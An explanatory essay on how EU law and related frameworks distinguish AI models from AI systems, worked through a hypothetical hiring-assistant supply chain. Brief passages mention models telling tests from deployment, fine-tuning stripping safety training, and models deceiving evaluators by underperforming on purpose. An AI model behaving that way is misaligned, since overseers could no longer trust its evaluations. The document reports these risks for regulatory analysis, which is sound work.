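# AI models and AI systems as the objects of regulation in law, standards and liability

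## What a model is, what a system is, and why the law has to choose

Much of AI regulation, including laws, technical standards and liability rules, depends on the distinction between AI models and AI systems. An AI model is a trained neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers and the structure needed to run them. An AI system is the product that people encounter, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications, and it contains one or more models along with other software. Often one company makes the model and another makes the system, so a duty that applies to only one of them may not cover the company that caused the harm.

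Legislators have handled this distinction differently. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has separate duties for models and for systems. California and New York have laws that focus on models and place duties on the companies that train them.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the objects and the parties. Firm A trains a general-purpose language model with 3×10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that engineers and legislators count to measure training). Firm B licenses the model and fine-tunes it, meaning trains it further, on old job applications with another 10^22 FLOP. B sells the result as a hiring assistant that reads applications and ranks the candidates. Employer C buys the assistant and uses it to decide whom to interview. B does only about 1/30,000 as much arithmetic as A, but it decides most of what a job applicant would notice.

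### The parts of an AI product

B's product is built on a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes them by hand. The architecture determines which units connect to which and what operations they perform. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most, such as the words on which the meaning of a sentence depends. Weights and architecture together are enough to turn an input into an output, a process engineers call inference.

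The rest of the hiring assistant is mostly ordinary software and text. B stores a system prompt, a standing instruction (such as "rank these candidates against the job description") that the software puts in front of every request. A retrieval database holds documents, such as C's vacancies and hiring policy, and the software adds relevant passages from them to the model's input. Tools let the model's output trigger actions, such as sending an email or booking an interview. Memory carries notes from one session to the next. Filters block some inputs and outputs. The interface is the screen where C's staff upload applications and read the rankings.

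The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the model as the "engine" of an AI system. The analogy is useful but limited, because a mechanic can point to where an engine ends, while experts have had trouble identifying where the model ends in an AI product.

### How "model" changed its meaning

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected existing definitions of the two terms, apparently the first systematic attempt to do so. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word like "definition" appeared within four words of a term like "AI model" or "AI system". They screened 896 papers and kept 37, and also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. Across all these sources, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" or its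 near-synonyms and 43 of "AI model" or its near-synonyms.

The ratio is rough because a definition found in both searches counts twice, many texts are paraphrases of others, and the academic search covered only English. Still, the imbalance fits the history, since governments had written about systems for years before they began to write duties for models. Even the EU AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own.

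Most of the official definitions derive from one textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2009). It describes an agent that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. Some agents also have a "model of the world", meaning knowledge of how the world works, which lets them estimate what they cannot observe. Sun and colleagues give the example of food spoiling in a closed fridge. The model predicts what different actions would lead to, and another part of the agent chooses the action.

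The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted this scheme in 2019 and named the textbook as its basis. The OECD's *The technical landscape* describes an AI system as having sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" between them that turns inputs into recommendations, predictions or decisions. The model is a representation of all or part of the system's environment. In the chapter's credit-scoring example, the software builds a statistical model from records of past borrowers, and a further step uses the model to produce a score. Sensors and actuators can be human, so the bank employee who refuses the loan may count as part of the AI system.

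The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) still called a model a "computational representation" of the environment, but added that models also "interact with" real or virtual environments. Sun and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a model that plays a game produces a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move. They also noticed that the framework's diagram has the label "AI model" where the 2019 diagram had "operational logic". The OECD said it redrew the diagram to simplify it, and it listed only mergers of other boxes (perceiving with data input, outcomes with acting). So the model's change from representing the environment to making decisions looks more like a by-product of that simplification than a considered choice.

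A 2024 OECD memorandum completed the change. It describes an AI model as "a core component of an AI system", the part that infers outputs from the system's inputs. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a summary of the memorandum, repeats this wording and admits that people interpret the word "model" differently. Sun and colleagues found five interpretations in the memorandum, including the old one of a representation of the environment, any function from inputs to outputs, and a policy that selects actions. The OECD also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside. EU legislators then aligned their own definition of "AI system" with the OECD's, and the wording now helps determine who owes legal duties.

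The drift in the meaning of "model" has a technical cause. Pre-training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, meant fitting it to a large body of text, and the result was a model of that text. Fine-tuning made it a more useful assistant but a worse model of the text, since it produces less offensive language than its training data contain. Nobody concluded that it had become less of a "model". Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the word now refers to the part that does the reasoning, whether or not that part represents anything.

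In Russell and Norvig's scheme, the model only predicts, so a legal duty about how it behaves would have made little sense. Once "model" means the component whose output determines the next word or action, legislators can sensibly set requirements for its behaviour.

### Where the model ends

Sun and colleagues propose working definitions that cover only present-day neural networks. They define an AI model as trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) and the architecture needed to use them for inference. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

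They began with three criteria, drawn from the OECD's 2024 wording, for deciding whether a part belongs to the model: it is a core component for inference, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after release. They then reduced these to two, so that a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Architecture fails the second test because it isn't trained, but they include it on the separate ground that the weights cannot compute anything without it.

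Applied to the hiring assistant, the test gives these results.

| Part of the hiring assistant | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's fine-tuning adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's system prompt | Text and tables of the paper differ | No | No |
| Retrieval database with C's vacancies | Yes, if B builds it into the product | No | No |
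| Output filter made of hand-written rules | Yes | No | No |
| Output filter that B trained | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Instead of altering A's weights, B can leave them frozen and add an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained numbers. The adapter is useless by itself, which is why Sun and colleagues count it and the weights as a single model. B has therefore changed the model, even though A's weights are the same. If B had only rewritten the system prompt, it would be selling A's model unchanged inside a new system, even if the two methods produced exactly the same rankings. The test depends on what a part is made of, not on how much it changes behaviour. That makes it easy to apply, but courts may care more about the change in behaviour, as one in Shanghai did when it convicted the developers of the AlienChat app partly over their changes to system prompts.

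The doubt about whether the system prompt is part of the system is minor here, because the prompt is outside the model either way. Sun and colleagues write that a stored prompt can be a core component of the system, but their tables exclude it because a prompt is an input. The answer would matter for a duty on the system. Their definition of a system includes its configuration, so a prompt that B stores and ships with the product seems to be part of the system.

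Trained filters are harder to classify. Suppose B trains a small classifier to catch rankings that look discriminatory. The classifier is a component and has trained parameters, so on the two questions it should be part of the model. But the answer in the tables is "maybe" in one place and "yes in some cases" in another, and a later passage on EU law treats output filters as system-level components without qualification. The paper's reasoning about adapters could resolve this. It treats trained parts as one model when they work together on a single inference and can't be used separately. A classifier can run alone, so it would be a second model inside the same system. A firm that adds a trained safety filter would then have made a model of its own, though almost certainly not a general-purpose one.

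Sun and colleagues leave other cases open, including whether an agent's tools are part of the system and whether retrieved data are, even though their tables give an answer for retrieved data. They also do not try to settle how much retraining makes a new model. They warn that compute is an unreliable guide to how much a model has changed, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove its safety training, while far larger updates may change less. B's one part in 30,000 is therefore poor evidence that the assistant still behaves like A's original.

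Commercial usage blurs the distinction further, because developers often sell weights, filters and a system prompt together and call the package a "model" (though some have renamed their documentation from "model card" to "system card"). Sun and colleagues answer that a seller whose product clearly contains a model is still a model provider, however the product is packaged. They accept that private contracts may put the boundary in different places, provided that some identifiable party bears each duty. This seems right, since the boundary is worth arguing about only where it decides who has to do something.

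### Four things a law can regulate

Legislators who worry about the hiring assistant can aim at the model, the system, the company or the use.

A rule on the model binds A, the only party that knows how the original training went, and reaches every product built on the model. But A knows nothing about C's vacancies or applicants. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds this weakness in the EU AI Act, where the information that makers of general-purpose models must pass on is too generic to address the risks of a particular deployer's set-up.

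A rule on the system would bind B, which is better placed to supply that information because it can test the finished assistant on realistic applications. But B did not make, and may not be able to inspect, most of what drives the rankings. It can also be hard to tell when the rule applies. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) describes the difference between model and system under the AI Act as legally uncertain, and points out that adding a user interface to a model is enough to produce a system. A researcher who puts a demo on a website may therefore create a system without noticing.

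Rules on use start from what C does with the software. A law can treat ranking job applicants differently from sorting holiday photographs, even when the same model does both, because ranking applicants can deprive people of their livelihood and sorting photographs can do little damage. The AI Act's high-risk categories are partly based on use, and Wernick and Meding list employment among them. The drawback is that harm can occur before any listed use begins, for instance when a model misbehaves during its developer's own tests.

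*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the company. It says that developers update the weights of their models almost weekly, so the object of a law tied to "the model" would keep changing, while the company would remain the same. Rules on the company could also cover its research practices, its safety procedures and the models it runs only internally. The paper concedes that its premise, that the practices of these particular firms pose unique risks to society, is contestable, and that lawmakers would have to guard against regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies end up steering the regulator. The approach has a clearer defect in the case of the hiring assistant, because a law aimed at the few firms that train the largest models would cover A but not B, although B wrote the instructions and chose the training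 data for ranking people.

Whichever target legislators pick, the other parties will adjust. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses regulation as a game between the parties that handle a model on its way to consumers, each of which contributes some of the training, testing, fine-tuning or distribution. A penalty on any one of them can disrupt the arrangement among them all. The paper also warns that rules enforced one by one on application developers might miss the largest firms, which have the most influence on how the technology develops.

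In practice, laws combine these targets. California's frontier law is triggered by a model's training compute but places the duties on the developer. The trigger for a duty is therefore separate from the party that owes it, and the object that must be tested may differ from both.

### Duties about behaviour and the evidence for them

A can lock up its weights or report its training compute whatever its model is like. Other duties turn on how the AI acts. If a law forbids the hiring assistant from marking people down for their age, then B's compliance depends on what the assistant does with real applications. Call this an alignment duty: a legal duty whose fulfilment depends on what an AI tends to do, whether or not the law contains the word "alignment". (Researchers use that word for the effort to make AI act as people intend.)

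An AI's propensity is what it tends to do, as distinct from its capability, which is what it is able to do. A's model is able to rank candidates by age, because any competent language model can follow an instruction to do that. The duty concerns whether the assistant ranks them by age without being asked.

Alignment evidence is anything that helps establish whether someone has met an alignment duty, such as test results, records of real use or documents about training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. The hiring assistant could pass verification by following B's instructions exactly, yet fail validation because those instructions favour recent graduates.

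Such evidence from one object often does not apply to another. A can run thousands of tests on its model before B has written a system prompt or trained an adapter, but no applicant will deal with the model in that form. B can test the finished assistant, but only on the applications it has, and C holds the records of actual candidates. Tests on the right object can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and it reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from deployment.

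The OECD warns that when a product keeps learning after release, its later adaptation may invalidate assurances about safety and performance that were sound at deployment. It suggests automated tests as part of each adaptation. In the hiring example, B or C would have to run these tests, because A may never learn that the assistant has changed.

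## The EU AI Act: separate rules for models and for systems

The EU AI Act began as a law about systems only. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and left most other systems alone. The provider, the company that develops an AI product and markets it under its own name, decides the intended purpose.

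A general-purpose language model does not fit this scheme. Firm A's model can draft a poem, debug a program or rank job applicants, and A does not have to name any of these as its purpose. A high-risk purpose appears only when Firm B builds the hiring assistant. Under the 2021 draft, B would have had to meet the resulting obligations, although A did nearly all the training.

The Council, where ministers of the member states negotiate laws, first tried to solve this while still regulating only systems, even though companies like A mostly supply models to other developers. In May 2022 its French presidency circulated a definition of general-purpose AI systems that included open-source software and covered tasks such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council's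 formal position of 6 December 2022 added a new title on general-purpose AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council settled its position. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", large models that other firms adapt to their own needs. France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they wanted codes of conduct for the models. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties on models but made most of them fairly light and reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models. Firms could use codes of practice to help show compliance. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes the addition of general-purpose AI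 as an attempt to regulate the whole value chain, from the firm that trains a model to the firm that sells the finished product.

### What counts as a system and what counts as a model

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a consolidated text of the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit. It "may" adapt after deployment, so a system that never changes still qualifies.

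The word "infers" is mainly what separates AI from ordinary software in the legal definition. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that inference includes both learning from data and reasoning over rules written by human experts. An AI system in the legal sense therefore doesn't need to contain a neural network, so the category is wider than Sun and colleagues' working definition. B's hiring assistant clearly qualifies because it infers a ranking from applications, and that ranking influences whom Employer C interviews.

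Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns to predict parts of the data such as the next word of a sentence, as a typical case but does not require it. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but excludes models still in research or prototyping before release.

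The Act does not define "AI model", so JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* derives a rough definition from Recital 97, under which a model is an essential part of an AI system but not a system by itself. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide interpretation but create no duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, a model needs further components, "for example a user interface", to become a system. The definition is somewhat circular, since one has to know what a system is to recognise a model. It is clear for A's bare weights but less clear for A's commercial service. Recital 97 treats access through an API (an interface through which other programs call the model) as one way of placing a model on the market, yet a model behind an API usually runs with filters and other software around it.

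A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot owes both the duties for models and the duties for systems. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties for models when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company would lose this exemption if it used the model to screen job applicants. Under the recital, models with systemic risk, the Act's label for large-scale risks of the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

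The Act also has a combined category, the general-purpose AI system, which builds on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. A's chatbot is an obvious example. B's assistant is harder to place, because the test in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100* is whether the finished system has the capability to serve many purposes. If only the system prompt stops B's assistant from writing poems, a determined user could probably still get it to write one. The classification has little effect, since the Act attaches few duties to general-purpose systems as such. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* also finds that these systems play a smaller role in the Act than general-purpose models do.

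The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. If B lets the assistant book interviews on its own, it is still a system built on A's model.

### What 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP decide

The lower of the two compute figures used in applying the Act helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. A model meets the indicator if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Engineers estimate training compute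 as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, so 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens for a model of that size.

The indicator can be wrong in either direction, and the guidelines allow for that. A large model that only transcribes speech might exceed 10^23 FLOP and still lack generality, while a smaller model might be general enough to qualify. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP, so the final presumption does not cover models that fall between the two figures. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

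The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP of total training compute, is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider owes the extra duties of Article 55. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive in doing so.

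A's model, at 3×10^26 FLOP, is 30 times over the higher figure and 3,000 times over the lower one, so A has little room to argue about either. For other firms, the presumption may fit less well over time. The legal standard changes as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold is fixed, so more and more models will cross 10^25 FLOP without being near the frontier. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold.

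Neither figure measures propensity. Two models with the same training compute get the same presumption even if only one deceives its users. This is defensible for a trigger, which only has to identify the models worth examining, but it means that all questions about behaviour have to be addressed under the duties that follow.

### The two sets of duties

The table compares the main duties on each side.

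| Articles | Object | Who owes the duty | Trigger | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | General-purpose model | Model provider | Placing the model on the EU market | Write technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content |
| 55 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | High-impact capabilities or designation by the Commission | Evaluate and attack-test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
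| 5 | Any AI system | Provider and deployer | A prohibited practice | Refrain from the practice |
| 9 to 15 | High-risk system | System provider | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Manage risks, test, govern data, document, enable logs and human oversight, achieve accuracy and robustness |
| 16 | High-risk system | System provider | The same | Ensure compliance with Articles 9 to 15, complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE mark, register |
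| 50 | Systems that talk to people or generate content | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | The system's function or output | Disclose that people are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content, label deep fakes |

Article 53 mostly requires documentation. A provider must record how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, but the article sets no standard for the results, so accurate documentation of a model that behaves badly would satisfy it. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, unless their models have systemic risk.

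Article 55 goes further by requiring A to mitigate the systemic risks it finds. If a risk comes from what the model tends to do, mitigating it means changing or containing that tendency, and the duty becomes an alignment duty. The article is too general to show when this happens, and the code of practice supplies most of the detail. The systemic risks include those that stem from the model's use, so A cannot limit its analysis to the weights.

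Under the rules for systems, the first issue is whether B's assistant is high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes employment. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and an assistant that scores applicants on their personal qualities almost certainly profiles them.

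B then has to test the assistant before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit its purpose. Under Article 10, B must examine its datasets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This is straightforward for the old job applications that B used in fine-tuning, but much harder for the trillions of words used to train A's model, which B has never seen. The wording of Article 10 does not clearly limit the duty to data that B collected. Article 13 requires B to provide instructions that state how accurate the assistant is and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups, so that C has this information. Article 14 requires B to design the assistant so that C's staff can understand, override and stop it.

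Several of these requirements apply to the model indirectly, as part of the system. Article 15 covers attacks on pre-trained components, as well as inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. B is therefore responsible for how A's model behaves inside the assistant, even though A's duties under Article 53 include no standard for that behaviour.

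Most of the evidence for this comes from B. Article 16 requires a conformity assessment, which for uses such as hiring is an internal check without an outside auditor. B declares that the assistant complies, takes responsibility for the declaration and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

Articles 5 and 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. If B added a feature that inferred the emotions of C's employees from their faces, Article 5 would ban it except for medical or safety uses. If the assistant writes to applicants by itself, Article 50 requires B to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated text in a machine-readable way.

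C is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. C must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. These duties do not require C to examine the model's internal workings, but C's logs may be the best record of how the assistant treats real candidates.

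### What A has to tell B

B is what the Act calls a downstream provider, a company that integrates a model into an AI system. Article 53 obliges A to give such companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission adds that A must offer this information proactively and keep it up to date. It lists these contents:

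- the model's intended tasks and A's acceptable use policy
- technical specifications, including the architecture, the parameters and the formats of inputs and outputs
- instructions, infrastructure and tools for integration
- the type, origin and curation of the data for training, testing and validation

This list does not include evaluation results. They belong in the separate documentation that A prepares for authorities, which the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, can request. Arguably, B cannot understand the model's "limitations" without knowing how it did in tests, and A may well publish some results anyway. But a downstream provider could receive everything on the list and still not learn whether the model tends to favour younger applicants. A may also withhold trade secrets.

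Article 25(4) could fill part of the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendments explicitly listed AI models among the things a third party might supply and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A written agreement is better than a standard information pack because the parties can fit it to B's product. For example, A could agree to let B run its own bias tests on the original model. However, a small firm may find it hard to get such terms from one of the few companies that train frontier models. The Act lets the AI Office recommend template terms for contracts with suppliers, but they are voluntary.

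### How the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its most visible effect was to separate the duties for models and the duties for systems in time.

| Rules | Start date before the Omnibus | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Most prohibitions in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
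| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

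The European Union justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their authorities. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on high-risk classification, which were due by 2 February 2026 and were published in draft on 19 May, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards were ready, with a latest possible date. The final law kept only fixed dates, so B at least knows when to be ready.

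As of December 2026, the Act regulates A's general-purpose model more closely than B's assistant, which ranks people for jobs. The Commission can fine A for breaching Articles 53 and 55, although A has until August 2027 to comply if it released its model before August 2025. B and C have to follow the prohibitions and the transparency rules, but B does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, documentation and bias checks for products like its assistant. The requirement for a written agreement under Article 25(4) has also been postponed.

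B might avoid the high-risk rules for longer by launching its assistant before 2 December 2027. The rules cover a system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear from the Omnibus whether replacing A's model with a newer one is a significant change of design. It would be strange if it were not, since the model determines most of the rankings.

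Another amendment makes some alignment evidence easier to collect. B needs to know some applicants' ethnicity or religion to test whether the assistant marks people down for it, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. B must protect the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers of models, so C and A could also run such tests, though it does not oblige them to.

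### Who supervises what

The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervised most systems. The Omnibus moved many systems to the Commission's side. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that build on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. There are four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

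- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems in the Annex III area of critical infrastructure
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, as far as Article 74(6) covers them
- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office is also exclusively responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. In both cases, it has power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

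This arrangement makes sense for A's own chatbot. A single authority can compare A's model evaluations with the chatbot's behaviour, order A to give access to the system and explain it, inspect A's premises in the EU and impose fines. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

Because B is independent of A, a national authority will supervise B's assistant while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. Suppose the assistant ranks older applicants lower, and nobody knows whether the tendency came from A's training or from B's. The national authority can demand B's test results and the AI Office can demand A's, but they would have to combine the results to find the cause. If A bought B, the AI Office would take over supervision of the assistant, even if its code stayed the same.

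### The ban on systems that make intimate images

The Omnibus also added a prohibition that applies to systems but can extend to the training of a model. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

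A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, such as a "nudification" app. The provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks it if two conditions are both met. The forbidden output must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions, without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse.

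Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists examples of safeguards. Data cleaning removes harmful material from the training set and refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, so both change the model's weights. Most of the others, including prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the weights. The recital does not prescribe a particular mix, so a provider could comply even if its model would produce the images, as long as a filter reliably blocked them.

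This is a fairly pure alignment duty, although it applies to the system. The recital expressly leaves providers free to develop the capability to generate images, so a breach depends on what the system does when someone asks for forbidden ones. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks to get around them. A provider would struggle to demonstrate that without trying such tricks on its own system. For child sexual abuse material, such a test could be a crime, so the recitals recognise evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as legitimate where national law provides a defence.

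If one follows Recital 97, a company that publishes only the weights of an image model has released a model but not a system. Because the ban covers systems, it would then seem to apply only when someone adds an interface. That person would be responsible for the safeguards, even though the company that trained the model was much better placed to build in refusals. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, but as a factor in judging what corrective measures are reasonable for a system.

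The ban can also apply to the hiring assistant. Suppose A's model can generate pictures too, and B lets C's staff use it to illustrate job advertisements. B is now the provider of a system that might produce forbidden images, and its first safeguard is A's refusal training. B's fine-tuning on job applications may have weakened those refusals, since even light fine-tuning can do so. A's tests would not show this because A tested the original weights. B has to test the finished assistant or add a filter. It may want A's help, but the ban already applies, and A's duty under Article 25(4) to agree on technical access starts a year later.

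## The EU code of practice: duties about how a model tends to behave

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out how A can meet its duties under Article 55. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, led the drafting of the third. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described that chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is also the part of the EU's rules that deals most directly with propensities.

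### Signatories and everyone else

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. If a company signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company adheres to the code. This makes A's position more predictable but not certain, because under the code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

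A company that has not signed the code owes the same duties under Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. It suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with the code's. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The code therefore influences companies that have not signed it, because they may have to justify every difference from it.

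The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Meta had announced it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

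Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them yet. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe these duties, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to single out the most advanced models.

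The Commission can enforce the duties on model providers by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The discussion below assumes that A has signed the code.

### From identifying a risk to reporting it

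A company first writes a framework that describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks across its models. It then fully assesses each model before release.

**Identification.** A compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It keeps those that are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain. A must always include four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, A develops scenarios of how the harm could happen.

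A might exclude age bias in hiring at this step. Discrimination is among the examples that A has to consider, but a small, old model can also score older applicants lower, so A could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Hundreds of hiring products may contain A's model, and under *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, systemic risk increases with a model's reach. That helps to show that the harm can spread at scale, but not that it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

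A provider may have no duty to examine even the specified risks, because that duty depends on the model's legal category. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they describe these judgements as subjective. ESM3 does not work in human language, so under the Commission's guidelines it probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model. Its provider would then have no duty under Article 55 to assess the weapons risk.

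To analyse a risk, A gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out the pathways to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A continues monitoring after release. The evaluations must cover the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are what the model's set-up allows it to do, such as browse the web. The "and/or" seems to let A leave out propensities where they have little bearing on a risk. Whatever it measures, A must reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose.

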